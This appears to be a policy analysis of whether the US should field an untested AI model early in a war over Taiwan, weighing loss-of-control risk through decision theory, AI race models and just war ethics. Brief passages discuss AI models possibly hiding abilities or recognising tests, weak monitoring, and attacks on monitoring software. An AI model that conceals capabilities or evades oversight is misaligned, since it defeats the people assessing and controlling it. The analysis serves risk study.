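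Extinction through losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet the median answer for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that answers depend heavily on what people think of when they read the question. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and they answered before the models of 2026 existed.

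The survey also covered all future AI, whoever builds it, whereas the government needs to know how much danger it would add by fielding one model six weeks early. A researcher who answered 5 percent might think that a single hurried model adds almost no danger, or that hurried models cause most of it.

Companies assess particular models, but they usually give their conclusions in words. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 or one in 1,000. The company listed as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believed.

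Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because alignment training or safeguards would prevent it. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

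The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' reasoning still matters for the Taiwan case, because safety that depends on limited ability disappears as models improve. The model the Navy wants is assumed to be clearly better than anything in service, so its predecessors' good record is little evidence that it would be safe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much fuller access, again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

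Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says even that is generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own improvement.

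A government can't avoid choosing, because waiting for the tests is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, makes a similar argument about AI, that risk management normally relies on rough and disputed expert estimates and has no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. How to use those estimates remains an open question.

### Trying a range of probabilities

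One approach is to apply the rule for shared losses to every probability that seems reasonable. In the table, as in the earlier example, the chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent and the risk starts at 1 percent. The illustrative ratios for Washington and Taipei are also the same as before.

| Added risk of catastrophe | Haste pays if C is below | Washington (C = 49) | Taipei (C = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
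| 0.01 percentage points | 989 | Field it | Field it |
| 0.1 points | 98 | Field it | Field it |
| 1 point | 9.3 | Wait | Field it |
| 5 points | 1.4 | Wait | Wait |

If every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of the limit, the government can decide without knowing which estimate is right. Washington's limit is about 0.2 percentage points, well inside the table's range, so it can't decide from the range alone.

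Washington could also average the risk estimates, weighting each by its probability. Suppose its advisers think there is a 90% chance that the model adds only 0.01 points of risk and a 10% chance that it adds 3 points. The average is about 0.3 points, so Washington should wait, even though the model very probably adds almost no risk. It should field the model only if it thinks the high estimate has less than about a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The average depends mostly on the worst estimates that people take seriously. Showing that such an estimate is probably wrong is therefore not enough to remove it from the calculation, though critics of AI safety sometimes dismiss these estimates as fringe views.

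The weakness is that someone has to choose the weights. An adviser who gives the high estimate one chance in 20 recommends fielding the model, and one who gives it one chance in ten recommends waiting. Neither could easily prove the other wrong. The tests are useful here because even imperfect ones could show that one estimate is much more plausible than the other.

Waiting may carry a risk of catastrophe beyond the 1 percent that the example assumes. A longer war gives American and Chinese leaders more time to use nuclear weapons, and defeat could strengthen a government that might later build dangerous AI itself. The choice therefore depends on the difference between the risk that fielding the model adds and the risk it removes, and nobody knows either number. Suppose fielding the model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk through loss of control but removes some risk of nuclear catastrophe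 by ending the war sooner. If it removes 0.1 points, the net increase is 0.4 and Washington should wait. If it removes 0.4 points, the net increase is only 0.1 and Washington should field the model.

### Choosing the best worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it doesn't require probabilities. If the worst result of waiting were defeat and the worst result of rushing were extinction, a government following the rule would have to wait.

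Maximin is appealing when the probabilities are guesswork, but it leads to extreme conclusions. It requires the government to wait even if haste would guarantee victory and the chance of extinction were one in a trillion. John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suitable only when the chooser has little idea of the probabilities, cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and faces other options with intolerable possible results. A government at war only partly meets these conditions, because it cares a great deal about winning.

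In the Taiwan case, maximin doesn't even give a reason to wait. Catastrophe is possible whether or not the Navy fields the model early, since the war could turn nuclear or somebody could lose control of another system. Both options have the same worst outcome. Comparing the next-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie, because either option can also end in defeat or victory. The options differ only in how likely each outcome is, which maximin doesn't take into account.

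Counting only the disasters that the new model itself might cause would restore the recommendation. A government concerned with outcomes has no reason to do this, because a nuclear war is just as bad for the people it kills whether or not the Navy's AI caused it.

### Making disaster less likely

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule that uses a little more information. In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), he considered choices in which every option might lead to disaster. His *disaster avoidance principle* is to choose the option least likely to lead to a disaster of any kind. The chooser needs to know which option that is, but not the probabilities themselves.

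Kavka's principle applies only when the chooser can rank the probabilities and the values but cannot put reliable numbers on either. All the disasters must be extremely bad and of roughly the same order, so that avoiding any of them matters more than which one happens. The probabilities, and the differences between them, must also be large enough to matter. Kavka had nuclear deterrence in mind, where keeping nuclear weapons risked a nuclear war and giving them up unilaterally risked Soviet domination. He thought domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, so the principle favored keeping the weapons.

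The result for AI depends on whether defeat counts as a disaster. In the original example, haste raises the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 3 percent but lowers the risk of either defeat or catastrophe from 50.5 percent to 41.8 percent. A government that counts both as disasters should therefore field the model, while one that counts only catastrophe should wait.

Kavka's condition that the disasters be comparable helps to decide which version to use. For people in Taiwan, with a ratio of 2.3, catastrophe is a little over three times as far below victory as defeat is, and one can at least argue that both are disasters. For Americans, with a ratio of 49, catastrophe is 50 times as far below victory as defeat is. Calling both disasters would hide the most important difference between them, so Washington should not use a version of the principle that counts the loss of Taiwan as a disaster.

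Washington could apply the principle to catastrophes alone, since extinction through AI and extinction through nuclear war are equally bad. It would then need to know only whether haste makes catastrophe of any kind more or less likely. But if early use of the model increases the danger from AI and decreases the danger of nuclear war, the government can't tell which option is safer without estimating roughly how large both effects are, and the principle was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

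### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Many people would refuse a bet with a good average result if it included a small chance of ruin. Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this can be rational, because a person may care about how the results are spread as well as their average. A careful person can start from the worst outcome, treat each better outcome as an improvement on it, and give the chance of each improvement less than its full weight.

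For the three outcomes of the war, Buchak's formula becomes

−C + r(1 − p) × C + r((1 − p)w)

The formula starts from the worst outcome, catastrophe, which is worth −C. The state avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, which improves the outcome by C, and goes on to win with probability (1 − p)w, which adds a further 1. The function r converts each of these probabilities into a weight. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected value. One of Buchak's examples of a cautious r squares the probability, so a 50 percent chance gets a weight of 25 percent.

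Squaring lowers the limit on C in the original example from 4.35 to about 2.4, because the ten-point gain in the chance of winning counts for roughly as much as before, while a small chance of catastrophe counts almost double. The limit falls further for a losing side. If haste would raise its chance of winning from 10 percent to 20 percent, the limit falls from 4.75 to about 0.7, because squaring shrinks small chances of victory the most. A losing leader who is cautious in Buchak's sense would therefore have more reason than others to reject a dangerous gamble that is unlikely to succeed, even though losing leaders often feel that they have little left to lose.

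Buchak does not require anyone to be this cautious, and two reasonable governments could use different weights. Her formula also needs a value for p, because it describes how much to dislike a known risk. It does not address how to choose when the risk is unknown. A government in that position could use the highest reasonable estimate for each option. In the Taiwan case, that might be 4 percent for fielding the model early and, if a longer war could turn nuclear, 4 percent for waiting. The choice would then depend on the chance of winning, so the most cautious government would have the same reason to hurry as any other.

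If the highest estimate for waiting were 2 percent instead, extra caution would favor the tests. Aversion to risk makes the safer option more attractive, but decision-makers still have to work out which option is safer. In a war over Taiwan, the answer depends partly on which models China would field during the six weeks and how well Chinese developers had tested them.

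## Whether the enemy's willingness to take the risk changes the answer

The United States can finish its tests, but it cannot make China do the same. If Chinese commanders field an untested model during those six weeks, the United States becomes more likely to lose the war, and people could still lose control of a Chinese AI system. This argument is the best reply to the objection that a catastrophe would fall on everyone, because it holds however terrible the catastrophe would be.

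### How the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the reply a mathematical form. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work that people do. The state that deploys it is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment I. With probability π its system is safe and it collects a prize V. If the system is unsafe, a disaster costs each state D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

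leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower deployed nothing, but it faces the same expected loss from disaster as the leader. That loss cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. Because D does not appear in this condition, even a disaster ten times as bad would not make either state more careful.

Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.9, the investment is 1, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A state with no rival would also count the expected loss from disaster, 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it would deploy only for a prize above 11/0.9, or about 12.2. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region." At a prize of 5, the leader's expected payoff is −6.5 and the follower's is −10, while both would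 get 0 if neither deployed. Each still tries to deploy, because it would rather lead than follow.

If the follower keeps a share S of the prize, the lower threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π) and the upper one (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). For any share below one half, the region exists when

D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the follower gets no share, any disaster, however small, creates the region. Tan's paper gives a different condition, D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π), which does not follow from the two thresholds. The region is a range of prizes, so its existence cannot depend on the size of one prize. This mistake doesn't affect the cancellation.

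### What the cancellation assumes

Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan justifies this by treating the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is underway. Suppose instead that if one state waits, the other deploys with probability q. Waiting then carries only q times the expected loss from disaster, and deploying pays when

πV > I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D

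| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. With even a 10 percent chance that waiting would prevent a deployment, a disaster ten times as bad requires a prize more than five times as large to justify the risk. Tan finds the same effect in a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the status quo and the prospect of a more destructive war deters a first strike.

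The model also ends as soon as one state deploys an AI system. In a war over Taiwan, both sides could deploy new systems, and each system would add its own risk. In the earlier example, skipping the tests raised America's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 1 to 3 percent. Suppose that skipping tests would help China just as much and add another two percentage points of risk.

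| Who skips the tests | Chance that the US wins, without a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1% | 0.495 − 0.01C |
| Only the US | 60% | 3% | 0.582 − 0.03C |
| Only China | 40% | 3% | 0.388 − 0.03C |
| Both | 50% | 5% | 0.475 − 0.05C |

By hurrying, America gains 0.087 and loses 0.02C whether China waits or hurries, so the limit on C stays at 4.35. America is worse off if China hurries, but it has no more reason to hurry itself, because the second untested model adds as much danger as the first.

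That result depends on the two models' risks adding together. They might not if both models had the same hidden fault, for example because developers in both countries had copied the same training method. If the American model added only one point of risk once China's was in use, the limit on C would rise to 9.2. If it added half a point, the limit would be 18.9, and if it added nothing, there would be no limit and Tan's cancellation would be complete.

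Chinese haste could also make the American model more valuable. Suppose the Chinese model can break into American naval networks and only the new American model can keep it out. America's chance of winning might then be 10 percent without its new model and 50 percent with it. Even if that model adds the full two points of risk, the limit on C rises to about 19. This argument is better than just claiming that China will do it anyway, because it includes a reason why the American model is needed. But it only supports using the model to defend networks, and testers could continue their work on its other uses.

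### When waiting pays against a rival who races

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, reaches a less gloomy result than Tan. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

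A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off going slowly. If c exceeds the gain, they are in a *coordination game*, in which each does best by matching the other. With A − B at 10 and x at 0.3, the gain is 2, so any c above 2 makes mutual caution stable.

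Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. One accelerating country is enough to impose all of c, so c cancels out of the other's decision, just as D does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the risk were higher with two countries accelerating than with one. If two imposed 2c, a country facing an accelerating rival could avoid the additional c by holding back. It would hold back whenever c exceeded (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is the same test as before, so a country would no longer need to know what its rival was doing.

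Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. Racing also improves a state's chance of getting there first, by an amount that depends on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. The winner's advantage, W, is 1 when the winner takes everything. In that case, their cost of catastrophe, C, is the catastrophe ratio, because it measures how much worse catastrophe is than a safe loss, in units of the gap between winning and losing.

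For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas make pausing the better choice when C is above about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, but only when C is above about 8.9 if the rival races. The threshold is higher against a racer because only the winner's system determines the risk, and a racer usually beats a state that pauses. If the rival also pauses, pausing removes a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Against a racer, it only reduces the chance from 15 percent to 12 percent, and it cuts the state's own chance of a safe victory from 42 percent to 18 percent.

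A state with a C of 49, the illustrative figure for Washington, should therefore pause whatever its rival does. A state with a C of 2.3, the figure used for Taipei, should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Roussel and colleagues find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, states will pause to avoid a less severe catastrophe. On this report's scale, the thresholds stay the same and C rises, because the same catastrophe is a larger multiple of the smaller advantage.

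The 15 percent figure comes from surveys about the arrival of superintelligence and is much too high for one wartime model fielded six weeks early. If racing carried a 2 percent risk, the same formulas would give thresholds of about 3.5 and 4.4. The enemy's choice would then hardly matter, much as in the Taiwan example. It matters more when the shortcuts are so large that whoever takes them will probably win.

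When rivals are unequal, the stronger side also has more reason to pause. Suppose one side would win four times in five if both paused or both raced. At the 15 percent risk, that side should pause against a racing rival if its C is above about 2.9, while the weaker side should pause only if its C is above about 14.8. Roussel and colleagues call it "subversion" when the leader is cautious and the other side is not. If the United States has the better models, it has more reason than China to test them, and also more reason to worry about what China will field.

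### Hostility and secrecy

War makes enemies hate each other more and know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how both conditions affect an AI race. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

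In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* toward the rival. At an enmity of 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. The catastrophe ratio is therefore (1 − e)/e, so the model's results can be compared with the earlier examples. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

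| Enmity | C | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 0% | 2% |

The alarming results occur when enmity is close to 1, where defeat seems nearly as bad as catastrophe. Two governments that both have a C of 49 would run a small risk even with perfect knowledge of each other. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing's leaders might have a far lower C than Washington's if they expected defeat to end their rule. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to the rival's victory.

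Knowledge increases the danger in this table because a team that finds its rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race and compares rivals who know each other's capabilities with rivals who know only their own. Openness is more dangerous when a small lead makes victory almost certain, but safer when luck matters more, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. A long war, with its many accidents and reversals, resembles the second case, though a battle decided by who first breaks into a network would resemble the first.

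Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the danger grows when the loser's technology affects the outcome as well as the winner's. In the Taiwan example, by contrast, the danger from a second model was a reason to hold back. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues average the two sides' safety, so each side's care has less effect. The example adds the dangers together, so each side can remove all the danger from its own model. Adding seems more accurate for two models running at the same time, since people could lose control of either one.

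Governments have often been wrong about how far ahead their enemies were. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

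The atomic bomb is an even closer precedent. Many scientists on the American project had feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterward because his reason for working on the bomb was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The belief that an enemy will go ahead anyway can therefore be false, and a program started because of that belief may continue after people learn the truth.

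### The claim to be the safer side

A government might accept all this and still hurry because it trusts itself more than its enemy. On this view, if someone is going to field a dangerous system, it should be the more careful side. Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in 2024. He thought that an American lead would leave time to deal with safety, whereas a close race would not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also quotes him as writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

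Tan's model shows how powerful the argument is. If a state thinks its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, deploying first is worth an extra D(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the "saviour premium." D is the harm a disaster would do. With D at 100, a state that puts its own safety at 90 percent and its rival's at 89 percent gains a premium of 1, which covers the whole investment. It would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Here a larger disaster makes haste more attractive instead of cancelling out, so the leaders most afraid of AI could be the quickest to deploy it.

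The reasoning is sound if the beliefs are true and deploying first keeps the more dangerous system out of use. In Tan's model it always does, because the first deployment ends the race, but in a war it might not. Suppose a hurried Chinese model would add four percentage points of risk and a hurried American one would add two. Deploying the American model reduces the total risk only if it lowers the chance that China deploys its own by more than 50 percentage points. It might do so by helping to win the war within days or by disabling Chinese data centers. Otherwise, both models would be in use, and the American one would have added to the total risk.

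If the United States rushes, China might become more likely to rush too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race when its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that races helps convince its rival that racing is necessary. Their argument concerns peacetime, when governments have years to influence each other. Six weeks into a war, Chinese commanders may already have decided, but they would still learn something from seeing an American model in the fighting earlier than anyone expected.

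A side's belief that it is safer than its rival is also hard to check. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who head three competing AI companies and can't all be the safest. Chinese officials could sincerely think the same about their own developers. If each side makes an honest but imperfect estimate, the one that most overestimates its own safety is the most likely to act.

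Careful testing is one of the best reasons a government could have for thinking its side is safer, but in the Taiwan case the government would be skipping the tests. Aschenbrenner's argument also favors testing, because if a lead is valuable for the time it leaves for safety, a government that never uses that time wastes the lead.

### Whether the rivals only lack trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing for superintelligence have a problem of trust. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage could frighten a rival into attacking. The system could also overpower its makers, or give the few people controlling it enough power to end democracy. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and would race only if it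 expected the other to.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. Many enemies could trust each other that much, but the trust required depends heavily on the payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with equal rivals and a 15 percent risk, a state with a C of 5 should pause if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that its rival will. A state with a C of 2.3 needs about a 67 percent chance.

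Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would go ahead. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, the United States should build. But suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back then leaves a 2 percent chance that China loses control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. If the United States wants only to stay secure, it should hold back if Chinese dominance would be less than about 44 percent as bad as losing control, which means C is above 1.25. The original conclusion that it should build depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad.

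Their solution is verification, meaning ways for each state to check that the other is keeping its promise. They think it could work because a project to build superintelligence would need large, recognizable facilities. That may be true, but a promise to finish testing a model before fielding it is much harder to check. Satellite images can show a data center but not whether a naval staff has waited for a safety report, and no government at war would let enemy inspectors read one.

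### What could survive the start of a war

Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which each country can punish the other for accelerating. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady progress meanwhile brings large benefits. War weakens both conditions, since a government that expects the decisive battle next month has little reason to protect its reputation for the following year. War also makes sabotage normal. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that in a single round, the United States and China would sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring both more growth. Attacking an enemy's data center might delay its model, but attacking the software that monitors the model could make a loss of control more likely.

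Enemies have nevertheless held back weapons during some of the worst wars. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks of poison gas, and Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Their armies hardly used gas on the battlefield, even when Germany faced total defeat. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned publicly that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Hitler's advisers told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. When Churchill wanted to consider using gas in 1944, his military chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate.

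Neither side needed to trust the other, because each could recognize a gas attack and retaliate with gas. Commanders also doubted that gas would help them much once both sides were using it. The restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, and the Nazis murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

A secret decision to skip safety tests has none of these features. The enemy might never learn of it. Retaliating in kind would mean fielding another untested model, which would increase the danger to the retaliating side. Commanders also expect AI to be very useful. The precedent applies better to conduct that the enemy can see. For example, each side could refrain from sending AI agents into the networks that control the other's nuclear forces, and threaten to respond if it found any in its own. The rule would be imperfect because agents can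 hide and investigators may not know who sent them.

Restraint also has to hold when an accident looks like an attack. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari, Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas injured hundreds of people and killed more than 80 servicemen. An Allied doctor traced it to the ship's cargo, so the Allies did not mistake it for a German gas attack. If an AI system did serious damage during a war over Taiwan, investigators would need to find out just as quickly whether someone had ordered it.

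The United States and China have begun creating a way to talk about such events. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A warning through that channel could help keep one side from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack.

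The announced wording covers incidents and an exchange of views, but does not commit either government to test a model before using it or to answer the other's calls during a war. China may not answer during a naval war, since it has refused contact during peacetime disputes. It cut off several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

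Other enemies have kept talking through third parties. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Russia and Ukraine made separate agreements with Turkey and the United Nations that let ships carrying Ukrainian grain cross the Black Sea. Inspectors from all four parties checked the ships near Istanbul. The arrangement lasted a year, until Russia withdrew. It worked for a time because both countries gained from it and inspectors could search the ships. A similar arrangement for AI would have to cover something equally easy to check, such as an agreed way to report that a system was out of control.

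Governments can also reduce the pressure to gamble by making defeat less terrible, and Tan proposes doing this by sharing the prize. In the numerical example, the follower would need about 48 percent of the prize before the leader would wait as long as is best for the two states together. No belligerent will give up half of what it wins, but it can limit its war aims. If Chinese leaders believed that they would lose Taiwan but stay in power after a defeat, their C would be higher and they would have less reason to field a dangerous model. Washington could promise to leave them in power without any inspectors, though Beijing would have to believe the promise.

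## What is owed to civilians, neutral countries and future people

A choice can be good for a country and still wrong people elsewhere, just as a factory that dumps waste into a river saves its owner money but harms the town downstream. The rule for shared losses can permit such a choice when a government applies it selfishly, because the government then gives no weight to harm to people abroad.

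Of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, 342.6 million live in the United States, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). China's official population was 1.405 billion at the end of 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026). Nearly four in five people therefore live in neither country. If the American government considered only its own citizens, it would leave out about 23 of every 24 lives at stake.

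If fielding the untested model raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 8.2 million expected deaths: about 340,000 in the United States, 1.4 million in China and almost 6.5 million elsewhere.

Counting everyone also changes how much risk a better chance of victory can justify. In the earlier illustration, defeat was 2 percent as bad as catastrophe for Americans and 30 percent as bad for people in Taiwan. With those figures, a US government that counted only Americans could accept about 0.2 percentage points of added risk for a ten-point gain in its chance of winning. If it gave every life equal weight, and nobody outside the United States and Taiwan had a stake in who won, the limit would fall to about 0.017 points, or one chance in 6,000. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, but the limit falls only by a factor of 12 because Taiwan's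 23 million people together have about as much at stake in the war as all Americans do.

Giving everyone equal weight may still not be enough. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that maximizing expected value makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering someone else. Most people do make this distinction. They admire a climber who risks a fall but would stop one who was kicking rocks onto the path below.

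### Necessity and proportionality

Just war theory is the main tradition of moral thought about when and how states may fight. Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three principles for conduct in war. *Discrimination* forbids deliberate attacks on people who are not fighting. The other two principles cover harm to these people that soldiers foresee but do not intend. *Necessity* requires soldiers to choose the least harmful means feasible, and *proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive compared with the good the attack is meant to achieve.

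The principle of discrimination forbids intentional attacks on civilians, so it would not forbid a government to risk an AI accident, which nobody intends. Proportionality is more relevant, but its usual examples are very different. Planners who bomb an arms factory expect to kill some people living nearby, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably never happen, and if it did, most of its victims would live far from the fighting.

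The principle covers the risk despite both differences. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, argues that any plausible version of it must take account of probabilities. He writes that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, but that most people think defending the country would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. As for distance, McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, says a defensive war would be clearly disproportionate if it would probably turn nuclear and kill millions or billions of people in uninvolved countries.

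These examples involve large risks, so they show that danger to neutrals counts but not how small it must be. On McMahan's account, someone responsible for an unjust attack may be *liable* to harm, meaning that the defender does not wrong him by inflicting it. The defender may do such an attacker more harm than the attacker threatened. A bystander is not liable, so a defender may harm her only to prevent substantially greater harm to others. People in Kenya would clearly be bystanders in a war over Taiwan. McMahan does not put a number on "substantially," but if it meant ten times as much, the limit would fall from one in 6,000 to one in 60,000.

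Hurka argues that a large democracy may kill invaders who want only to absorb it, even if they would spare everyone who surrendered. Such aggression threatens the political rights of millions for many years, comes with a threat to kill, and violates something citizens regard as a home. That is a strong reason to let Taiwan and its allies fight, but it concerns what they may do to the invaders and does not settle how much danger they may create for Kenyans.

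The US government might also reply that its first duty is to Americans. Hurka allows a government to give its own civilians more weight than the enemy's, but he doesn't discuss neutral civilians there. Frances Kamm, another philosopher of war, has suggested that soldiers should give neutral civilians more weight than their own. That seems too strong as a general rule, but it makes some sense here, since Americans would benefit from victory and Kenyans mostly would not.

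The United States also cannot easily blame China for the resulting harm. Hurka considers whether an enemy's wrongful choices reduce the defender's responsibility for the harm that follows, but leaves the question open. He does reject the extreme view that an aggressor is to blame for every evil that results from its resistance, because it implies that NATO would have done nothing objectionable by going to war over Czechoslovakia, even knowing that nuclear war would result. The excuse is even weaker if an American model escapes American control, since the model could do damage without any further decision by China.

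Necessity may be the harder test for haste to pass, because the government has alternatives. Lazar writes that when a less harmful option is also less likely to work, we must ask whether it reduces the expected harm enough to require the defender to accept the lower chance of success. Suppose that using the new model only to defend networks would give the Navy seven of the ten points it hopes to gain, with a tenth of the added risk. The government would then have to justify the other nine-tenths of the added risk by the remaining three points alone.

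Waiting could lead to the deaths of American sailors, which is a serious reason against it. But on the traditional view, as McMahan describes it, soldiers must accept a greater risk to themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians, up to a point. People disagree about where that point lies.

### Whether anyone has to consent

In 2022 Noam Chomsky argued that Ukraine should make concessions to Russia, partly to spare Ukrainian lives. McMahan (2024), in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, replies that Ukrainians have the right to choose between enduring more war and accepting subjugation. With grave reservations, he applies similar reasoning to cluster munitions, which leave unexploded bombs on Ukrainian soil. But he agrees with Chomsky that larger risks to the world could make even Ukraine's just defense disproportionate. By the same reasoning, people in Taiwan may accept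 a high risk of dying for their freedom but may not accept that risk on behalf of Kenyans.

McMahan accepts the uncomfortable consequence that an aggressor can make it wrong to resist by threatening something terrible enough. This seems to reward nuclear blackmail. The AI case is easier to accept in this respect because the danger comes from the defender's own equipment, so a government that finishes its tests is not giving in to a threat.

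*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting the people involved into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically troubling. The roles in an American decision to field the model early might look like this.

| Group | Exposed to a catastrophe | Benefits if the US wins | Decides |
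|---|---|---|---|
| American leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American citizens | Yes | Somewhat | Only through elections |
| People in Taiwan | Yes | The most | No |
| Chinese citizens | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| People in neutral countries | Yes | Perhaps indirectly | No |

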